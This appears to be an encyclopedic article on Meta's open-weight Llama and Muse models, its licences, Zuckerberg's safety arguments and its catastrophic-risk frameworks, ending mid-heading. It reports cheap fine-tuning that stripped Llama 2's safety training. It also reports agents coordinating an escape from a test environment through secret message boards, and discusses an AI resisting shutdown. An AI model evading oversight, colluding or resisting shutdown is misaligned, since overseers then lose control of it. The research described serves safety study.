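# Meta as a frontier AI developer: open weights and safety

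## Open research and the Llama models, 2013 to 2024

Meta Platforms is the American technology company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It also develops large language models, which are AI systems that produce text by predicting one word after another. From 2023, its Llama models were among the most capable that anyone could download. Four parts of Meta's record matter for safety: the Llama releases, the Muse models that followed from April 2026, its rules for catastrophic risk, and its rules for what chatbots may say to children.

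On 9 December 2013 Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced an AI centre in partnership with New York University and chose the NYU professor Yann LeCun to run it, Lever (2013) reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*. The lab became Facebook AI Research, or FAIR; the letters now stand for Fundamental AI Research. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, went to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to recruit for the lab in person, Meta recalled on its tenth anniversary. FAIR's researchers published their papers and much of their code, including PyTorch, a programming framework that many AI developers use. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described the priority as "working out in the open" in Meta's *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR*. Sharing papers and software libraries carried little risk, but it was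 less clear that the same held for capable language models.

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, while developers of open-weight models publish them for download, usually without the training data and often under a restrictive licence. Most of the cost is in pretraining, the initial training on trillions of words. Fine-tuning, which costs much less, trains the finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Developers use it for safety training, in which they train the model to refuse harmful requests. This changes the same weights that open-weight developers publish, so anyone who downloads them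 can change them again.

### From LLaMA to Llama 3.1

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, presented models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta approved applicants case by case. Meta said these limits would "prevent misuse". Days later, in March, the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

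US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg about this in June 2023. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, and that it "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment". In a small test, they had asked for a note in which someone poses as a person's son and begs for money. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was uneven because ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA a raw research model, but the senators were also objecting to Meta's release of a raw model with few restraints. They granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. They asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights on its own servers, and whether it had any rule for when a model should stay private. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined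 to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's "open science-based approach", and that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

Six weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 with Microsoft as its preferred partner, no longer limiting access to selected users. The models came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and were free for research and most commercial use. In *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama*, Meta (2023) wrote that it believed releasing the models openly was "safer" because thousands of outsiders could test them and report problems.

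This time Meta built protection into the weights of the chat models. The technical paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes three stages of safety training. Meta first trained the models on hostile prompts paired with safe answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores each answer for safety and training favours high-scoring answers. Finally, it added a preface to prompts telling the models to be safe and responsible, and trained them to give the resulting answers without the preface. Staff and outside contractors also attacked the models to look for gaps. But Meta also published the pretrained versions, which had not gone through any of this training or testing.

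Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, the latter in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the company trained the largest on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using over 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Llama models had by then been downloaded more than 300 million times. Meta called the 405B model the first open model at the frontier. That description was fair, since the model ranked second of the 67 tracked at its release in the capability index of the research organisation Epoch AI, according to its *Llama 3.1-405B*.

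### The licence and the word "open source"

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets anyone use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, within limits. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Developers who redistribute the model must display "Built with Llama". If they use its outputs to improve another model and distribute that model, they must begin the new model's name with "Llama". An acceptable use policy forbids many activities, including weapons development, military work, malware, fraud and the operation of critical infrastructure. The Llama 3 licence also banned using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but Meta removed that clause in 3.1, as the line-by-line comparison *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows.

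Fortune (2023) read the 700-million-user clause, which dates from Llama 2, as a way to lock out rivals. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, considers the clause one of two reasons why Llama does not qualify. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it argues that the user limit breaks the definition's fifth point, which forbids discrimination against groups of users, and that the acceptable use policy breaks the sixth, which forbids discrimination against fields of use. It defends the sixth point on the grounds that nobody can foresee what a tool will be good for. Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets, and Meta's ban on critical infrastructure could shut out work of great public value. In a later post, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the organisation added that some newer versions exclude people in the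 European Union altogether.

The Initiative's objection to the use restrictions is in tension with safety, because those restrictions give Meta its only legal recourse against people who misuse Llama. That recourse is weak. Meta can terminate the licence, after which the user must delete the model, but it cannot check whether the user has done so, and the prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter someone planning a fraud.

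### Zuckerberg's case for openness

On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected open models to overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken closed operating systems because so many people improved it.

Part of the case was commercial. He wrote that developers could run the 405B model on their own machines for about half of what a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o would cost them. But Meta conceded in its own announcement that the model demands computing power and expertise that the average developer lacks. The saving is therefore real mainly for organisations that already have both, or that can manage with the smaller versions.

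Zuckerberg also wanted independence for developers and for Meta. A developer who holds the weights does not have to worry that a supplier will change the model, raise the price or look at private data. Meta had spent years building apps under Apple's rules for the iPhone and did not want a competitor to have that kind of control over its AI products. It did not depend on selling access to models, so it lost little revenue by giving them away. Developers who use Llama still depend on Meta to keep publishing, however, because the old weights stay available but quickly fall behind newer models. By 2026 the 405B model had fallen to 169th of 248 on Epoch AI's list.

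In discussing safety, Zuckerberg distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse and argued that open models should cause fewer accidents because anyone can examine them. This argument has some merit. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that the open release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. But developers must also be able to correct the flaws that people find. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its own open-weight model, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people hold. Linux users install security patches to protect themselves, but a person who downloaded a model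 for its flaws will keep the flawed copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may also study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

On deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can hold small bad actors in check because they have far more computing power. In his view, keeping models closed would leave power with a few companies and would not stop hostile states, which could steal the weights anyway. He thought harm should be measured by what a model adds to the information people can already find with a search engine.

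The counterargument is that computing power helps defenders more in some fields than in others. It may help against spam or malware, where a large company can scan for attacks and repair its software. But an attacker with a biological weapon needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to detect an outbreak, develop a vaccine and deliver it. Comparing a model with search engines at the time of release also does not establish what the model will add later. Casper and colleagues point out that modest further training can lift a model well above its advertised abilities, and that developers understand this effect poorly for open weights. Zuckerberg returned to the danger of concentrated power in an essay of August 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the essay along with an objection from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre asked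 why Meta thought that anyone could control a system far smarter than people, a concern that distributing such systems widely does not address.

Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed in some qualitative way and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible. That left open which abilities would count and who would judge. Meta's framework of February 2025 put the condition into a formal procedure. By the summer of 2025 he was more guarded in public because of the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*.

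### LeCun on extinction

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left around the end of 2025, went further than Zuckerberg. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea that AI might wipe out humanity was "complete B.S." He had several reasons, and some could be right even if others were wrong.

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Evolution gave people and other animals a drive to survive and compete, the paper said, but machines will have no such drive unless someone builds it in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in a public exchange on Facebook that year that a machine needs no such drive to resist being switched off. If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee and a person might switch it off, its best plan includes preventing that if it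 can, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. LeCun responded that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective, and that engineers would correct mistakes as they came up. Both agreed that a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, but they differed over whether designers will get the goal right, or notice in time if they have not.

LeCun also held that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they lack a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. Even if he is right, this affects only when the question of how to control such intelligence arises, since he wanted to build systems that do have those abilities.

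A third argument was that nobody could have written safety rules for jet airliners in the 1920s, and that manufacturers later made engines reliable by improving them step by step. The comparison with aviation fits open release poorly, because authorities can ground a faulty aircraft fleet but nobody can recall model weights that others have downloaded.

### How long safety training lasts

Within months of Llama 2's release, two overlapping groups of researchers tested whether someone could remove its safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest chat model with one graphics processor and a budget under $200. Its refusal rate on their test set of harmful requests fell from 95% to 0.6%. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) also spent less than $200, on the 13B model, and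 refusals on a different set of requests fell from 99.03% to 2.11%.

A refusal rate measures whether a model will answer, and is weak evidence of whether the answer would help a criminal. The results are also three years old and concern models that are weak by today's standards. They do establish that Meta's main safeguard for Llama 2 worked only until a user removed it. Lermen and colleagues concluded that developers should test for this before they publish a model, since they cannot reverse the decision afterwards. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release.

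Researchers have since tried to make safeguards that last. One line of work trains models to resist later tampering or tries to make them forget dangerous knowledge. Developers often report that these methods withstand thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams test the methods, even the best fail after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small update of the weights.

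Filtering the pretraining data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on biology with possible weapons uses, so their models never learned what an attacker would want to restore. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The models, which had 6.9 billion weights, withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the older methods could, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that protein models trained without viral proteins likewise did worse on viruses and as well as before on everything else.

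A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. It therefore could not simply have replaced the training that Lermen and Gade removed. It is unclear whether filtering can work in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Even resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps may give little protection, since an attacker might complete them in minutes for tens of dollars.

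For these reasons, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone. The protein paper, published a month earlier, calls the protection of open-weight models "an unsolved problem". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers published the weights, even with safeguards. The only dependable protection for such a model is to keep its weights private, and Zuckerberg's own condition would lead to the same decision.

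### Llama Guard and the developer's share

Meta also tried to limit misuse by releasing safeguard models to run alongside Llama. Llama Guard, introduced in December 2023, is a language model that labels a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe and gives the category of any harm. Meta published a third version with Llama 3.1, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records, and added Prompt Guard, a filter against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Meta says it always meant the Llama models to work inside a larger system with safeguards like these.

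Much of the safety work on a system built with Llama falls to its developer. Meta does the safety training, tests the model, and supplies filters and a guide to responsible use. The developer decides whether to install the filters, and must follow the use policy and tell users of any known dangers. The licence provides the model "as is" and makes the developer "solely responsible" for judging whether it suits the purpose. When Meta runs Llama itself, as in its WhatsApp assistant, it has both sets of duties.

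This division is reasonable for a business that wants a well-behaved product, and the filters save it a lot of work. But the division offers no protection against someone who wants the model to behave badly. Casper and colleagues consider such filters valuable to release with open weights, but "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model.

Meta also joined four outside bodies in these years, none of which can stop a member from releasing a model. In 2016 it helped found the Partnership on AI, whose members subscribe to shared principles and work on voluntary guidance. In December 2023 it launched the AI Alliance with IBM to promote open development; members contribute to joint projects. In February 2024 it joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which asks members to sign a research agreement with the government's standards agency and to contribute expertise. Meta joined the Frontier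 Model Forum in May 2024 and was still a member in 2025. The forum admits only companies that build frontier models and asks them to show a commitment to safety and take part in its research.

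## A new laboratory and the Muse models, 2025 and 2026

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. It published the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it later delayed. Meta advertised Maverick's high score on LMArena, a public ranking in which people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The score, which ranked second, came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not made available to download. The published version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy in the way it expected of developers, and it tightened the rules.

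Some critics also accused Meta of training the models on test questions. A Meta executive said at the time that this was "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026). LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026, after leaving the company, that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different tests. Both statements can be true, since a developer can pick the best version for each test without training on the questions. LeCun had not led the Llama 4 team and had fallen out with the new management, but his account fits what happened at LMArena. He also said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

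### Meta Superintelligence Labs

In June 2025 Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and recruited its co-founder Alexandr Wang. The price was a reported $14.3 billion, according to TBS Graduates' *Meta launches Muse Spark, first model in major AI overhaul*. At the end of the month Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer.

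Meta then recruited heavily from its rivals. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Bosworth told Meta employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the offers were not simple signing bonuses. In August, *The New York Times* reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old researcher.

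That month Meta split the division into four groups. A small one called TBD Lab would train the largest models, two others would handle products and infrastructure, and FAIR would continue as the research group. FAIR kept its name but lost some of its independence, because Wang wanted its ideas to feed into TBD Lab's training runs. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. LeCun, Meta's best-known advocate of open research, had built FAIR and now reported to Wang. In November, while Meta was reconsidering what to publish, he announced that he would leave to start a company working on systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

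### From closed models to partly open ones

Zuckerberg was guarded about open release in a letter of 30 July 2025, "Personal Superintelligence", which also set the goal of a superintelligent assistant for everyone. On the same day, he gave investors a commercial reason for caution, saying that few outsiders could run the largest models and that publishing them might therefore mainly help competitors.

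Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta called the model the product of a "ground-up overhaul" and reported that it had rebuilt its pretraining methods in nine months. Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to their results, and estimated that the new methods needed less than a tenth of the computing power that Llama 4 Maverick had needed to reach the same level of ability.

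Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its earlier strategy. Fortune (2026) judged the model "even more proprietary" than its rivals' paid models. The rivals sold access to developers, while Meta ran Muse Spark in its own apps and let selected partners try it through an API, which let them send requests to the model on Meta's servers. Zuckerberg promised to add open models to the Muse family later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

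Meta announced Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). In early August it released version 1.2, a coding-focused update that it had trained together with Meta's programming tool, Muse Code (Willison, 2026).

The first open Muse model, Muse Glimmer, followed on 10 August. According to Hugging Face (2026), it has 30 billion parameters and Meta made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. It has no limit on users and no list of forbidden purposes, the two features of the Llama licence that the Open Source Initiative had objected to.

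Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported, but it took nine weeks. By then Meta had released two stronger models. Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, and Meta would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Muse Wonder followed on 12 October with a more powerful variant, Wonder Full, and Meta offered both only through its own services (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). On 15 October Meta published the promised weights under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was version 1.2.

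The newest model, Muse Ember, is Meta's smallest. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), dated 9 November, lists its API price as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Ember scored 36 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests and is run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task.

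### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests. It can take in a million tokens at once. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A small firm or a well-funded criminal can therefore run it without a data centre.

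Meta gave this version extra safety training because users might run it without outside filters. The training seems to have reduced performance only slightly. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, put the loss at about one point on the Artificial Analysis index. The training should make ordinary products built on the model safer, but Meta's release post did not report whether it would withstand the kind of cheap fine-tuning that had undone Llama 2's safety training. Meta had also filtered the pretraining data of the original Muse Spark, and credited this filtering with helping the model refuse requests about biological and chemical weapons. If version 1.2 inherited the filtering, it is probably a more durable protection than the extra safety training.

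Meta's post describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Lambert reads it as requiring a company to get a separate agreement with Meta if it puts the model in a product and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business. That would affect far more companies than Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of forbidden uses. Companies may use the model internally for research and applications. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

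Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, linked the release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. But the exemption covers only models that are truly open source and pose no systemic risk. A model whose licence has a revenue limit and forbids some uses probably doesn't meet the first condition.

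Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model, as Meta claimed. Lambert agreed that it led "by quite some margin", and estimated that it and a model from the American company Reflection had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. Without them, more than 20 Chinese models would have ranked above the best Western one. Muse Spark Open still trailed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Chinese companies had released in July and August. Among closed models, Lambert placed Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

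Muse Spark Open probably added little to what an attacker could do in October 2026, because anyone who wanted to use a strong model without a developer's supervision could already download a better one from China. This reasoning would not apply to a model that was the best available.

### Zuckerberg's argument from the balance of power

On the day Meta released Glimmer, Zuckerberg set out his philosophy in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He criticised what he called the conventional view of safety, in which developers take enough time to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. He argued that people want different things, so any single system would have to favour some values over others and could not be benevolent to everyone. He concluded that safety must come from a balance of power, as in a democracy. If everyone has superintelligence, he argued, people with competing interests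 will hold each other in check.

Zuckerberg is right that no system can satisfy everyone, and a company that controlled the only superintelligence would have alarming power. But much AI safety work tries only to prevent a system from deceiving its operators, resisting correction or helping someone cause mass death, which is a more modest aim than universal benevolence. People who disagree about taxes or religion can agree on that aim. Disagreement about values is a reason not to let one system rule, but it does not settle whether developers can control the systems they distribute.

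He supported his conclusion with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today because money and skill would matter less. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses first.

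The courtroom suits his argument unusually well because both sides follow the same rules, a judge decides between them, and the loser can often appeal. Even there, equal access to a model would not make the two sides equally strong. According to the essay, Meta will offer free versions and auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could pay for an AI lawyer to reason for longer.

Zuckerberg also redefined alignment, which usually means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. He accused other companies of using alignment to impose their own values, citing a model that refused to help write a letter to parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. For Meta, alignment would mean that an agent shares its user's goals, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

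Few people would defend the refusal in his example, but the definition leaves the hardest cases to those boundaries. An agent that faithfully shares a fraudster's goals is aligned in Zuckerberg's sense, and only the boundaries protect the victim. For a closed model, Meta decides where they lie.

He then argued that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, "we will have solved alignment". This does not follow, because users who can tell whether an agent books the right flight still cannot easily tell how it would behave in a rare situation where it had much to gain from deceiving them. People also adopt products for convenience despite doubts about whose interests the products serve. Meta's own social networks have billions of users, and Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* pointed out that New Mexico has designated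 the company a public nuisance over dangers to children.

### Attack and defence in software and biology

Zuckerberg's case is strongest in software, where one patch can protect every computer that installs it. He cited the AI platform Hugging Face, which had recently used open models to fix weaknesses after a security incident. He expected AI to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

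The difficulty is the period before that, because many hospitals and small businesses update their software slowly, while an attacker can use a new weakness at once. Zuckerberg partly accepted this and proposed that AI companies lend engineers to the government and give it unfinished versions of new models, so that it could secure critical systems early. The proposal is sensible, but it protects people by giving defenders a head start rather than by giving everyone the same ability at the same time.

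He was more tentative about biology. He observed that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wanted AI companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, and he asked governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve treatments faster. He also said Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

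The historical record is only limited reassurance, because lack of skill may have stopped would-be attackers as much as lack of motive, and a capable model could supply that skill. Defence against disease is also far slower than defence in software. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record, and factories then had to make billions of doses. Faster approval would shorten only part of this process. Controls on materials are more promising because they work before anyone falls ill, whichever model the attacker used.

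Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that Zuckerberg never explained how to handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The objection is a good one, and it applies most strongly to open models. If Meta waited for a harmful example before changing course, it could not recall the open models it had already released.

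### Whether AI agents would check each other

Platformer's broader complaint was that Zuckerberg had turned safety into a question of who holds power over AI, when it is also uncertain whether anyone can control AI at all. Aguirre had made the same point about systems far smarter than people. Zuckerberg did address this concern, saying he wanted many agents with different owners, and several leading laboratories whose models have different values, so that no single system could dominate.

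This could help if one agent went wrong and the others did not. But copies of the same model are likely to share faults, and they may cooperate. In the summer of 2026, according to Platformer, OpenAI agents set up secret message boards to coordinate an escape from a test environment, and set them up again after the company deleted them. Those agents came from one developer, so the episode is weaker evidence about agents from rival companies, but it is a reason not to assume that many agents will restrain each other by default. A balance among AI systems also might not favour people, because two powerful agents can restrain each other while neither does what its owner wants.

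In the essay, Zuckerberg also expected that any laboratory that did not let its AI spend substantial computing power on improving itself would fall behind. A self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same hardware, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and others build enough data centres to run self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals.

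Zuckerberg's own figure undermines this argument. If a self-improving system has 5% of the world's computing power and uses it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it has about 84% of the effective total. Even with 1%, it would have roughly half. Holding most of the hardware protects people only if their agents receive the same improvements almost immediately. Zuckerberg noted elsewhere that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, but that could be too long if a system improves itself quickly.

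He also suggested that several laboratories might reach this stage together and check each other, though he saw no clear reason to expect their systems to be benevolent. If one showed signs of harmful behaviour, the laboratories should "coordinate and adjust". That requires them to notice the signs and slow down together, yet he warned in the same essay that delaying American releases by even a month could give foreign rivals the lead. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July asking the US government to prepare a way to slow development. Platformer reported that one signatory was Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research.

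### Why the best model stays closed

Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them "for themselves". Two months later Meta withheld the weights of Muse Wonder. Kitson reported that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

This is consistent with a strict reading of the essay, which promised only "some" open models, and Meta does let customers use Muse Wonder. The essay also predicted that defenders would have better models than attackers in some cases, which is an argument for withholding the strongest weights. But customers who use a model through Meta's servers depend on Meta, and Zuckerberg promised in his 2024 letter to end that kind of dependence on a supplier. If power over AI needs to be widely shared, letting people rent access to a model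 from one company does much less to share it than letting them own a copy.

The gap between the two kinds of access may also be larger than it appears from test scores. Meta compared Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3, both newer than the version people can download, on tasks that the company had not targeted in training. Wonder Full did better than expected from its scores on familiar tasks, which Meta attributed to a larger and stronger base model.

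Commercial interest explains some of the policy. Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and Platformer noted that his proposals, from faster construction of data centres to legal protection for distillation, suited Meta well. He defended distillation on the principle that anyone may learn from whatever they can observe, but the Muse Spark Open licence puts conditions on what others do with that model's outputs. Meta's decision to launch Muse Ember as a paid service is also hard to explain by safety alone, because the model scored lower than Muse Spark Open on the Artificial Analysis index.

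## Meta's rules for catastrophic risk and how they have been applied

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other AI companies made voluntary commitments on severe risks. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep it below that level. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit that served as the deadline.

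The first framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would rate each frontier model's risk as moderate, high or critical. It could release a moderate-risk model, but the instruction was "Do not release" for a high-risk model and "Stop" for a critical-risk one. In either case, Meta could go ahead once it had reduced the risk enough.

Critics objected mainly to the test for the top rating, which was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That test is hard to meet because there is usually another way to do the same thing. A model could save people planning a poisoning years of work and still not meet it, since they might have managed with textbooks and a hired chemist. A second weakness was the definition of a frontier model, which covered only models that exceeded the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. A company that trailed its rivals,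 as Meta did with Llama 4, could therefore argue that it had no frontier models to rate.

### What the second version changed

Meta fixed both problems in version 2, dated 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* applies to any model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing ones, or that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Meta defines this as being "a material factor" in the catastrophe. Meta also added a third risk area, loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

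Meta softened the instructions, changing "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". A model now reaches the high rating more easily, but staff are then instructed to add safeguards and proceed. The practical change is smaller than the new labels suggest, because the first version also allowed release after safeguards. The new version does rely more on Meta's judgement that the safeguards work.

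Meta kept some of the old wording in its rules for the critical level. A model is critical if further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if deploying it would "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta promises to protect the weights of such a model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, it attaches no such condition to protecting high-risk models, which are less dangerous.

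By October 2026 Meta was using a third name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it described this framework only as covering "the most severe risks" and setting thresholds for release.

### How Meta rates a model under version 2

Meta's procedure starts with possible catastrophes rather than with models. Meta lists outcomes that would be devastating, could plausibly happen, could not be caused today without general-purpose AI, and would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition excludes harms that build up gradually, which Meta leaves to other processes, along with issues such as child safety.

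Meta writes threat scenarios for each outcome. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill learns to carry out complex laboratory work with dangerous agents. In another, an attacker breaks into a normally defended network for much less money or time than would be possible without frontier AI. Stronger Chinese models were already available when Meta published Muse Spark Open, but that is not a reason to give it a lower rating, because the hacking scenarios use a world without frontier AI as the baseline.

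Meta then tests the model before adding safeguards, often using a version it has trained not to refuse. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a rating based on the results. If the rating is high, Meta adds safeguards, tests them, and estimates the residual risk. Meta can release the model only if that residual risk is moderate or lower.

To test hacking ability, for example, Meta begins with simple challenges, each with a single target and minimal defences, and gives the model ten independent attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category at least once, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the planned release until it has run harder tests. If all the challenges were equally difficult, a model that succeeded in only 13% of single attempts would reach 75%, because its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.87^10,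 or about 75%. Meta wants these first tests to be sensitive, so that a model that falls below the threshold is very unlikely to be dangerous.

The harder tests resemble real attacks. The model might have to break into a network of several machines with standard defences, or find and exploit a serious flaw in widely used software. A model that completes one break-in within ten attempts, without setting off an alarm, gets a confirmed high rating. If the model can do nothing like this, its rating drops to moderate or lower and Meta can release it without special safeguards against hacking.

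### Refusal scores and open weights

Meta gives an example of the standard its safeguards against biological weapons must meet. On BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of tricks to get around its training. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier releases, but 40% is a low standard for a product that millions of people can use, because it allows unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the questions under attack.

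Refusal scores are much less informative about an open model than a closed one, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, as researchers did with Llama 2. Users of a closed model cannot change it, and Meta can watch for repeated attempts to get past its refusals. Version 2 therefore assumes that attackers of a closed model will try clever prompts, and that attackers of an open model may also continue its training. Before publishing weights, Meta commits to doing such training itself, in the dangerous field, to find out how capable an attacker could make the model.

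The most important test result for an open model is what it can do after hostile retraining. A high refusal rate shows that the model will behave well when users leave it unmodified. It should not lower the model's risk rating if a retrained version could still substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

### The ratings of the Muse models

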